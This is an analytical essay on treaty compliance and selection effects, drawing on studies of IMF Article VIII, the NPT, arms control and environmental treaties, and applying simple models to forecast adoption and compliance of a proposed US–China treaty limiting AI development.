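In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars argued that states generally comply with treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and unforeseen social or economic change, so they recommended technical help and better dispute resolution rather than punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was good but denied that it supported this advice. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts after losing most of their rehearsals. She ought to find out whether the orchestras have switched to easier music before she cancels the remaining rehearsals.

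A treaty is easy if it is shallow, meaning that it requires states to do little they wouldn't have done anyway. Downs and colleagues found that several well-kept agreements were shallow. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let their nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, though later amendments went much further. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more than any of these, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan, for example, built a cruiser a fifth larger than it had announced.

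Some deep agreements did hold, at least for a time. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty. Downs and colleagues give this case less weight because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so Moscow's earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because whenever a state gives up something valuable, one can say afterwards that it must have stopped wanting it.

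Their argument shows that a compliance rate alone doesn't measure a treaty's effect, but not that the effect is small. The size of the effect would have to be studied for each treaty.

### Compliance and treaty effect in an invented example

Suppose half of all states are willing to accept some restriction and half are reluctant. The willing states are much more likely to ratify a treaty containing it and to comply after ratifying. They would also mostly observe the restriction without a treaty.

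| | Willing states | Reluctant states | States that ratify | All states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify | 80% | 20% | | 50% |
| Comply if bound | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Show restraint without a treaty | 85% | 10% | 70% | 47.5% |
| Treaty effect (points) | 5 | 20 | 8 | 12.5 |

The first two columns are assumptions, and the others follow from them. Willing states make up 80% of those that ratify, so compliance among ratifiers is 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 30% = 78%. If every state were bound, compliance would be 60%. A forecaster who pictures a typical state under the treaty would therefore use 0.60 in the chain instead of the correct 0.78.

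The same selection also reduces the treaty's effect. Of the states that ratify, 78% show restraint, but 70% would have done so without a treaty, so the treaty adds 8 percentage points. Across all states it would add 12.5 points, because it would have the largest effect on reluctant states, most of which don't ratify.

Someone studying this treaty from outside would see none of these percentages for willing and reluctant states. She would see that 78% of members show restraint and that 25% of non-members do. The gap is 53 points, and it has two parts:

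observed gap = treaty effect on members + difference there would have been anyway

or 53 = 8 + 45. Most of the statistical work on treaties is an attempt to separate these two parts. It is also easy to correct for only half of the problem. If she subtracts the 47.5% restraint rate of all states from the members' 78%, she gets 30.5 points, almost four times the true effect.

The example depends heavily on the 85% figure, which assumes that willing states would hold back even if nobody else had to. That may be true of torture or currency controls but is doubtful for a race. A government might sincerely want to slow AI development and still refuse to do so alone. If only 20% of willing states would show restraint without a treaty, the treaty effect becomes 60 points among ratifiers, compared with 45 for all states, while compliance among ratifiers stays at 78%. So a treaty can still change ratifiers'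 behaviour a great deal if screening selects states that were waiting for an assurance about their rivals.

### Currency restrictions and Article VIII

The most detailed attempt to separate screening from constraining concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. They can accept it whenever they like but can't formally take the promise back. The IMF neither rewards members directly for accepting nor punishes them for declining, so the article is a good case for studying the effect of a promise by itself.

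Beth Simmons began the dispute in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). She argued that a government that accepts Article VIII stakes its reputation with investors on keeping its currency policy open, and so tries harder to avoid restrictions. Her data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for non-signatories. This 50-point gap is close to the one in the invented example and just as hard to interpret. After controlling for economic conditions and other measured differences, Simmons estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

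Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. She noted that IMF officials usually encouraged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. After controlling for measured differences, countries in that period already behaved like signatories.

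Governments may have removed restrictions before signing to be sure of keeping the promise they were about to make, in which case the treaty caused the improvement. Von Stein doubted this for several reasons. Countries were more likely to impose restrictions in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were trying to protect a new reputation. Long before the four-year period began, countries that would eventually sign also differed from those that never did.

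Controlling for measured differences can't deal with a government's private commitment to open markets, because nobody has measured it. Von Stein therefore used a selection model, a method developed by the economist James Heckman. She estimated three equations together:

- how likely a country is to sign;
- how likely a signatory is to impose restrictions;
- how likely a non-signatory is to impose restrictions.

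Each equation contains measured factors and an error term for everything unmeasured. If commitment to open markets makes a government more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the error terms in the first two equations will be negatively correlated. An ordinary regression does not account for this correlation, so it attributes the effect of the commitment to the treaty. The selection model estimates the correlation and corrects for it, provided the error terms follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve).

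For signatories, she estimated the correlation at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1, which is strong evidence of screening if the model is right. For non-signatories it was −0.34 and could have been due to chance. With the correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions during its first year of open payments, but the effect almost disappeared from the second year on.

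Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They did not dispute that Article VIII screens. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, those that expect to break it should avoid making it, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. A government that meant to comply may also face an unforeseen crisis and refrain from imposing restrictions because it has signed. Evidence of screening therefore doesn't count against constraining, though it does mean that a raw comparison of signatories with non-signatories overstates the treaty's constraining effect.

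Their technical criticism was more damaging. To make her model work, von Stein had included a variable marking the years after a country signed. Every country marked this way has signed, so the variable predicts signing perfectly for those observations. The estimation method then has no well-defined answer, even if the software prints one. In the reply's reanalysis, the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

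Simmons and Hopkins also showed that the correction for selection explained little of the gap between the two estimates. They switched off the correction in von Stein's model by fixing the correlations at zero and reran it. The estimated effect for a country that had restricted payments in the previous year rose only from about 13 to 16 points, well short of 27. Most of the difference came from other choices, above all how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

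They made their own estimate by matching each signatory with a non-signatory that had resembled it beforehand. They divided the data into six-year periods and looked for countries that signed in the fifth year. There were 66 such cases and 1,634 possible comparisons, but most of these were with countries that had almost no chance of signing. They found suitable partners for 42 to 47 of the 66. The members of each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. The two groups were also similar in openness to foreign investment and membership of the world trade regime, which served as rough measures of political will. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 points in the same year and by 24.2 points in the next. The 95% confidence interval just includes zero for the first figure and runs from 3.9 to 43.1 for the second.

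The reply weakens von Stein's estimate more than her suspicion. Matching only adjusts for measured differences, and a finance minister's convictions might not show up in trade membership. It is also hard to attribute the 17.7 points for the year of signing to the promise itself, because the IMF generally didn't let countries accept Article VIII while they had restrictions in place. The unmatched signatories seem to have been the most eager to sign, since the average estimated chance of signing was 0.43 for all 66 signatories and about 0.33 for the matched ones. The result may therefore describe hesitant signatories better than typical ones.

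Most of these estimates are consistent with an effect of 10 to 25 percentage points in the first year or two, but there is little evidence of what happens afterwards. Even an effect near the low end isn't trivial. In one of the reply's more cautious calculations, a country that had lifted its restrictions a year earlier had a 0.24 probability of reimposing them if it hadn't signed and 0.11 if it had.

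### Nuclear weapons, human rights and placebo treaties

Arms control is closer to AI than currency policy is, and membership in its treaties also shows screening. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States were less likely to ratify if they had military conflicts, which give a motive to build a bomb, or nuclear-related resources, which give the means.

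The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, is harder to assess. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, counts thirteen statistical studies. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had mixed or insignificant results. It describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the best of them. Fuhrmann and Lupu matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated probability of ratifying. The yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

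That would be a large treaty effect. According to the two men's tests, only a large unmeasured difference between the two groups could reverse it. But CSIS doubts that statistics can settle the matter, because governments that want the bomb have good reason to look like governments that don't. Its analysis also describes a kind of state that is easy to miss when estimating screening. A government may ratify in good faith and then lose power to one with nuclear ambitions. The new government may find it hard to leave the treaty, since expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty can therefore constrain such a state strongly even though the state originally found it easy to sign.

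Historical cases have the same problem. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) examines how Australia and Switzerland, which had both considered nuclear weapons, decided whether to ratify the NPT. Australia signed reluctantly in 1970 and ratified in 1973, a few weeks after voters elected a Labor government that opposed having a bomb. A comparison of Australia before and after ratification would show a clear improvement, but the election could explain both the improvement and the ratification.

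Lupu had tried a different correction in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013). He inferred a government's preferences from its record of joining many other treaties, as one can infer a legislator's politics from her votes, instead of guessing which economic or political variables reflect them. He then matched states with similar preferences. The convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's rights, while the Convention Against Torture and the main treaty on civil and political rights had no clear effect on the abuses they forbid. His method can't detect a preference that applies to one treaty alone, such as one arising from a secret weapons programme.

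Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran a placebo test of corrections like these in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor to each. About 34% of the models showed a statistically significant effect of membership, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance. In some models, membership appeared to reduce torture or lengthen lives.

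Trade could conceivably have those effects, so they repeated the test with a convention regulating trade in endangered plants and animals. That convention did about as well, and in one model it appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8%. The usual statistical remedies didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

Many of the 94 models come from the same study, so they aren't 94 independent tests. The false results also ran in both directions, so they don't show that estimates of treaty effects are always too high. Chaudoin and colleagues recommend asking how strong unmeasured selection would have to be, relative to measured selection, to account for the whole of a result. The NPT estimate looks fairly robust by that sort of test. Even so, a forecaster should use a wide range for any treaty effect taken from this literature, and for most treaties that range should include zero.

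### When inspections separate honest states from cheats

Governments can't see each other's intentions, but the terms a state accepts may reveal something about them. Any state that admits inspectors loses some money and secrecy, but one that plans to cheat also risks exposure. Strict inspections might therefore attract honest states and put off cheats, which would raise compliance among members even before inspectors found anything.

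Let B be the benefit of membership, c the cost of hosting inspectors, p the probability that they expose a cheat, and L the loss from exposure. An honest state joins if B is greater than c. A state that intends to cheat stays out if B is less than c + pL. Inspections separate the two when

c < B < c + pL.

With B = 10, c = 4 and L = 30, cheats stay out if the inspectors have more than a 20% chance of exposing them. If existing members impose sanctions on outsiders, raising the benefit of joining to 20, the inspectors need more than a 53% chance. Pressure brings in more states, but it makes their membership less informative. The MIRI draft relies on such pressure for a good reason, since a state outside the agreement could be dangerous, but a forecaster shouldn't then treat joining as much of a sign of good intentions.

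(The formula leaves out a cheat that decides to stop cheating and join honestly. That would be deterrence, which is a reason to treat detection and compliance together.)

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a real test of the condition. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the nuclear material the government had declared. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex they had visited regularly. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors stronger powers. States that accept it report on much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors take environmental samples and visit undeclared locations at short notice. Acceptance is voluntary for most states.

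More than 140 states had brought a protocol into force by the end of 2024. North Korea, Syria and Iran had not, as the condition predicts. Iran signed one in December 2003, after its secret enrichment plant was exposed. It applied the protocol without ratifying it, first until early 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with the major powers. Both times, other governments were offering relief or threatening penalties, and Iran stopped applying the protocol when the bargain broke down.

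However, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt had not accepted it either. Brazil wanted to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil and Argentina had also been inspecting each other since the early 1990s. Egypt objected to new obligations while Israel stayed outside the NPT. For these governments, the burden of inspections, or of appearing to accept an unfair bargain, may have outweighed the benefit. Refusal is therefore only a weak reason to suspect a state that has something legitimate to hide.

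Acceptance is also a weak signal from most of the states that accepted, because they have hardly any nuclear industry to inspect. The informative cases are countries like Japan and South Korea, which had large nuclear industries. In 2004, months after its protocol took effect, South Korea reported that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The test is also partly circular, because refusing the protocol is one reason people suspect a government of cheating.

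In an AI treaty, the United States and China would be in Brazil's position, because both have military and commercial secrets in their data centres. Their willingness to admit foreign inspectors would therefore be some evidence that they intend to comply. But under the MIRI draft each could veto challenge inspections, which lowers p for the two states whose intentions matter most. Their agreement to permanent monitoring of declared data centres would be better evidence than their agreement to challenge inspections.

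The condition also assumes that governments consider whether they might break a treaty before they commit to it. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor tested this assumption in *No False Promises* with 95 American policy professionals, including former members of Congress and trade negotiators. Each participant read about a hypothetical trade agreement and rated how likely they were to sign it. Half of the descriptions, chosen at random, included prompt and credible punishment for violators. Participants were then told their own country had a 50% chance of being unable to comply, and they rated the agreement again.

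Participants' willingness to sign fell by 0.74 on a five-point scale, or roughly 15 percentage points. Formal punishment added only about three percentage points to the fall, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that participants were thinking of reputation and informal retaliation, partly because the more patient ones reacted more strongly.

This suggests that even a treaty without penalties screens out some governments that expect to fail. But Hafner-Burton and colleagues reminded all participants that default could damage the country's credibility, and people may claim to be more scrupulous in a survey than they are in office. The experiment also concerned a country that might be unable to comply, whereas a government that plans to break a treaty secretly doesn't expect its reputation to suffer.

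### Members that joined and cheated

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992.

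The convention has no inspectors, so c and p were both close to zero and joining gave no information about intentions. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had secretly kept its own programme. If Soviet leaders believed it too, inspections might have both caught them cheating and removed a motive for it. An AI treaty without verification would invite the same suspicion, because a secret training run would be hard to rule out.

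Iraq and Libya were members of the NPT when they tried to acquire nuclear weapons. Libya probably joined in bad faith, because Muammar Gaddafi's government had reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China before ratifying in 1975. It later bought centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and gave up the programme in December 2003. Iraq ratified in 1969, but its secret enrichment effort began only in the 1980s, and nobody has shown that the government of 1969 was planning it. A forecaster would count both as failures of compliance, but better screening of states before they joined could have stopped only Libya.

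Few members of the NPT have cheated, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has left in some fifty years. The average compliance rate across roughly 190 members is misleading, though, because most never wanted a bomb or could not have built one. Libya alone mattered more to the treaty's purpose than dozens of members with no nuclear programme. An average would be misleading for an AI treaty too, because most states could comply without doing anything.

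The states that ratify a treaty can also be the ones more inclined to violate it. James Vreeland found in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) that dictatorships with several political parties tended to torture more than other dictatorships and to join the Convention Against Torture more often. His explanation is that rulers who share some power face organised opponents, and that they torture some of them and sign the convention as a concession to the rest.

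In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued that a dictator who signs and goes on torturing makes his prosecution more likely if he falls. By taking that risk openly, he shows his opponents that he intends to do whatever it takes to stay in power. They found that authoritarian leaders who signed held office longer and that torture continued.

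If selection were reversed in the invented example, perhaps 40% of willing states and 60% of reluctant ones would ratify. Compliance among ratifiers would then be 54%, below the 60% for all states. The calculated treaty effect would rise to 14 points, but only because of the table's assumption that binding a reluctant state improves its behaviour by 20 points. If the state joined to cheat, the improvement should be close to zero.

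A dictator who tortures mainly harms people in his own country, and other governments often do little about it. Rival powers would watch compliance with an AI treaty more closely because a violation would threaten them. The biological weapons case is therefore a better guide to deliberate cheating. That treaty gave cover to one of its most powerful members, and nobody could check whether members complied.

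### A treaty that needs two particular states

All of these studies compare states that joined with states that didn't. An AI treaty like the MIRI draft leaves little room for that kind of selection, because it needs both the United States and China and can't rely on only the more willing great powers joining. Selection could still occur among other countries that make chips or host data centres, although the threat of sanctions would weaken it.

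In this case, adoption selects the circumstances in which Washington and Beijing agree. They might sign after a crisis, under particular leaders, or when neither expects to win the race. The percentages in the invented example can describe this if "willing" and "reluctant" stand for a government's mood at a given time. Each government is willing half the time. When willing, it ratifies with a probability of 0.80 and complies with a probability of 0.90; when reluctant, those probabilities are 0.20 and 0.30.

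If the two moods are unrelated, the probability that both governments ratify is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If both ratify, the probability that both comply is 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, compared with 0.78 for a single state. If they share the same mood, because the same events alarm or reassure them both, the probability of joint ratification rises to 0.34, and the probability of joint compliance given ratification rises to 0.77. The probability that both ratify and both comply then rises from 0.15 to 0.26. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether what persuades one government also persuades the other, and one government's willingness is not enough to show that. An accident that frightened only the Americans would be closer to the first calculation.

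Circumstances can also change, perhaps more easily than the long-standing differences between states that von Stein found. If the shared mood is as likely to be bad as good ten years after ratification, the probability that both states comply in that year falls from 0.77 to 0.45. Von Stein drew a similar conclusion about Article VIII, where the promise seemed to have little force once the conditions behind it had changed. The 1987 missile treaty is a similar case. Moscow signed it under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2014 the United States accused Vladimir Putin's government of violating it, which Russia denied, and in 2019 Washington withdrew. For a treaty that may have to last for decades, how well it constrains later governments therefore matters more than the goodwill of those that sign it.

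There is little direct evidence about how strong that effect would be. Nobody can match the United States and China with similar pairs of countries that didn't sign. The estimates for Article VIII and the NPT come mostly from states that great powers could pressure, and a great power has less to fear from leaving a treaty than those states do.

How the United States joins an agreement may help predict whether it will keep to it. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so it usually needs support from both parties, and support that broad may outlast a change of president. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 missile treaty both passed by huge majorities, and each lasted about thirty years before a president withdrew. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump left it within three years. Three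 agreements prove very little, but a forecaster who expects an AI agreement to rest on a president's signature alone should probably lower her estimate of American compliance after the next election.

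## How strict terms lower adoption and raise the treaty's effect

Negotiators who are short of votes in the Senate can often win some by weakening the treaty. A forecaster estimating an AI treaty's chances today therefore doesn't know its final terms, which affect every link in the chain. Strict terms would achieve much more than weak ones, but fewer governments would accept them, and those that did would be more tempted to cheat.

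Suppose governments will consider either a weak treaty or a strict one, with equal probability. Each treaty's reduction in risk is measured against having no treaty and accounts for cheating, so it covers every link in the chain after adoption.

| | Weak treaty | Strict treaty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Cut in risk if adopted | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Expected cut in risk | 2.5% | 4% | 3.25% |

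Multiplying the two averages gives 0.275 × 42.5% = 11.7%, more than three times the true average of 3.25%. The product is too high because ten out of eleven adoptions are of the weak treaty, so the expected cut in risk given adoption is 11.8%, not 42.5%. By contrast, when a crisis raises every link, multiplying averages gives too low an answer.

The 11.7% would be correct for a treaty halfway between the two, with a 0.275 chance of adoption and a 42.5% cut in risk. Such a treaty would be better than either of the others, but it may not be possible. Support could collapse as soon as a draft allowed foreign inspectors into data centres, however mild its other terms. A training limit set slightly too high might also bring no benefit.

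The strict treaty has the higher expected value even though it probably won't be adopted. But if its chance of adoption were below about 3%, the weak treaty would be the better proposal, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 3% chance.

### Free riders and hard bargaining

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why ambitious treaties may attract few members. No world government exists to hold states to their promises, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

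A simplified version of his model has 20 identical countries. Restraint costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4, so no country would act alone. If three countries acted together, each would gain 12 − 10 = 2, and none would leave, because the other two would then quit as well. A fourth member would leave, since it would save 10 and lose only 4 while the other three continued. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain 70 if all 20 took part.

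If the benefit were 0.6 instead of 4, the treaty would hold with 17 members, but each country would gain only 2 even with full membership. In this model, large numbers of states join only when the gains from cooperation are small.

The result assumes that states outside the treaty enjoy its benefits without restraining themselves, and that members can punish a defector only by abandoning their own restraint. It is also less discouraging for a treaty that depends on two states. If restraint by either the United States or China set that country back 10 units and gave each of them 6, a country acting alone would lose 4, but each would gain 2 if both acted. Neither would therefore act alone, and neither could leave without ending the treaty.

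States can also fail to reach an agreement that they would all keep. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that first choose between two deals. Each state prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Once they agree, each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

Patience helps with cheating, because a patient state won't sacrifice years of cooperation for a short-term gain. But a patient state also holds out longer, since it would enjoy the better terms for years. When the states don't settle immediately, the expected wait is

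(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x is what the first state's preferred deal is worth to it each year, y is what the other deal is worth to it each year, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If x − y = 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10%, the expected wait is one year. If the states are more patient and r is 2%, the expected wait is five years.

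Fearon's model allows only two deals, and he acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can split the difference. Even in his model, some outcomes involve no delay. The model shows that a long horizon can obstruct a treaty, but not how often it does.

An AI treaty's terms partly determine how long it lasts. A pause that might last for decades gives each government a reason to fight over every veto and threshold. In the model, states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation are shorter-lived, so a five-year treaty might be easier to conclude, but governments could spend those five years preparing for it to expire.

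In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be enforceable. If Washington and Beijing began to bargain seriously over strict limits, that would suggest both thought monitoring could work, and a forecaster should raise her estimates for detection and compliance.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Strict limits usually need close monitoring, which can itself put states off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to check. Monitoring has to satisfy both of them:

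- It must catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay, which sets a minimum level of openness.
- It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Stricter limits tend to raise the minimum, because hiding one nuclear weapon gives a large advantage to a state allowed none but little to a state allowed a hundred. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

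Coe and Vaynman found this problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped people trying to overthrow him.

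In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The two researchers picked the cases, and much of the evidence is officials' stated reasons. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also object that inspectors will spy. Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that inspections were less dangerous than their generals claimed, but they may have reconsidered because they already wanted a deal. The evidence from warships is more convincing because the same governments, in the same years, limited little except what they could count from outside.

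Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft AI treaty. They propose developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that inspectors could visit less often. If these worked, they would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor. Until they do, a strict treaty would need the kind of inspection that states have most often refused.

The restrictions themselves also require large sacrifices, because AI chips have so many civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology. Scher and colleagues accept that adopting their draft would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead.

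### Depth and participation in 211 environmental treaties

If strict terms put states off, strict treaties should have fewer members. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They read each text, recorded whether it contained certain provisions, and counted its ratifications up to 2006. They adjusted for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

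| Provision | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, could be chance |
| Enforcement | +6%, could be chance |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Targets therefore reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement didn't noticeably reduce it. Other comparisons of this kind have also found little support for the trade-off, according to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade regime. One theoretical explanation is that the trade-off disappears if each member can set its policy at a different level (Gilligan 2004). Different levels work for tariffs but would be risky for superintelligence, because the member with the loosest limit could endanger everyone.

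If the strict treaty in the invented example were only 30% less likely to be adopted than the weak one, its chance of adoption would be 0.35 instead of 0.05. The true average cut in risk would then be 15.3%, and the shortcut would give 18.1%, an error small enough to ignore in most forecasts.

There are two good reasons not to use the 30% in this way. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may be largely nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. Their data also begin only when a finished text is open for ratification. If negotiators had already dropped or weakened the strictest proposals to attract members, the study would underestimate how much strictness deters states. Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes largely from the negotiations themselves, which failed over inspections before there was a text to ratify.

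A count of ratifications also gives every country equal weight. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had well over a hundred members, but the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty could get as many ratifications as Kyoto and still fail at adoption.

### Penalties and better detection

Heavier penalties can deter cheating, but they may also deter honest states from joining, because inspectors sometimes accuse an honest state of cheating. We can extend the earlier condition, under which inspections keep out cheats, to include this risk. As before, B is the benefit of membership and p is the probability that inspectors catch a cheat. The term c now includes the burden of the restrictions, and L is the penalty. A member gains g by cheating, and q is the probability that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest member. Staying outside is worth 0.

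An honest member can expect B − c − qL, and a cheat can expect B − c + g − pL. Honest membership is better than both cheating and staying outside when

g / (p − q) < L < (B − c) / q.

With B = 10, c = 4, g = 9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, any penalty between 20 and 120 satisfies the condition. If stricter terms double both the cost c and the gain from cheating g, to 8 and 18, the lower and upper limits are both 40. No penalty then satisfies the condition, because one large enough to stop cheating would also keep honest states away.

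Better detection solves this without discouraging honest states. If p rises to 0.8, penalties between 24 and 40 work again. Reducing false accusations helps even more, because it lowers the minimum penalty that works and raises the maximum. With p back at 0.5 and q cut to 0.02, the range is 37.5 to 100. This favours rules about chips over rules about research, since an inspector can count chips but has to judge whether an experiment is forbidden.

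However, detection burdens members if it exposes their secrets. If the inspections that raised p to 0.8 also raised c from 8 to 9, the upper limit would fall to 20, below the 24 needed to deter cheating. The model also depends on someone being able to impose the penalty, which is doubtful when the cheater is a great power.

### Starting weak, or starting with fewer states

Governments can try to avoid the trade-off by adopting weak terms first and tightening them later, as in the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch. In the two-treaty example, if s is the probability that the strict treaty follows once the weak one is in force, the expected cut in risk is 0.50 × (5% + s × 75%). If s is 0.2, the expected cut is 10%, compared with 4% for proposing the strict treaty at once. Even if s were only 0.05, staging would give a slightly larger expected cut, about 4.4%.

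The calculation ignores how long the weak stage takes. The historical evidence about s is also mixed. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no targets for reducing chemicals, but governments added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The 1963 partial test ban committed its members to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but states did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that ban has never entered into force. The partial ban had dealt with fallout, the public's greatest worry.

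Governments can also see where a staged treaty is meant to lead, so if the first stage makes the last one likely, they will bargain over the first as though it were the last. The first stage is easy to sign if they can easily stop halfway, but then s is low. MIRI explains that the technical body in its draft could tighten the training limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the Executive Council objected. The power to object should make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but they could also use it to keep the limits loose.

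A strict treaty could also rely on fewer states. MIRI argues that a coalition could restrain outsiders by controlling the supply of AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced ones. Outsiders could buy neither the chips nor the equipment, and their existing stock would wear out.

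In Barrett's model, each new member makes it more attractive to stay outside and enjoy the benefits for free. This reverses if outsiders lose access to chips, supervised computing and export markets for their AI services, because staying outside then becomes less attractive as membership grows. MIRI adds that monitoring is most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost, so it wants the large economies to join first and pay for most of the monitoring. Assistance for poorer countries would also help if they respond as they did to environmental treaties.

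A smaller coalition would still need the United States and China, whose consent is the hardest to get, and the cooperation of Taiwan, whose government Beijing doesn't recognise. It would also be less effective than a universal treaty. MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage can't eliminate the danger, because researchers could move abroad and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Limiting the coalition therefore makes a treaty more likely to be adopted but less effective, a milder form of the trade-off that strict terms create.

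### Whether a crisis removes the trade-off

A frightening AI incident would raise the cost of having no agreement. In Fearon's formula, raising that cost from 5 to 10 for each state cuts the expected wait for an agreement from a year to six months. Governments might then accept strict terms that they would otherwise resist for years.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the incident could make a treaty less likely if it also showed how powerful AI is. A secret project would then be worth more, so each side would demand closer monitoring of the other. If the incident didn't make data centres any less sensitive, closer monitoring would be no easier to accept than before.

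Suppose a crisis raises the chance of adoption from 0.50 to 0.90 for the weak treaty and from 0.05 to 0.30 for the strict one. The strict treaty's chance rises far more in proportion, but it is still only a third as likely to pass as the weak one. If both are equally likely to be proposed, the expected cut in risk is 14.3%, while multiplying the average chance of adoption by the average effect gives 25.5%. This shortcut now overstates the cut by 11 percentage points, compared with 8 before the crisis.

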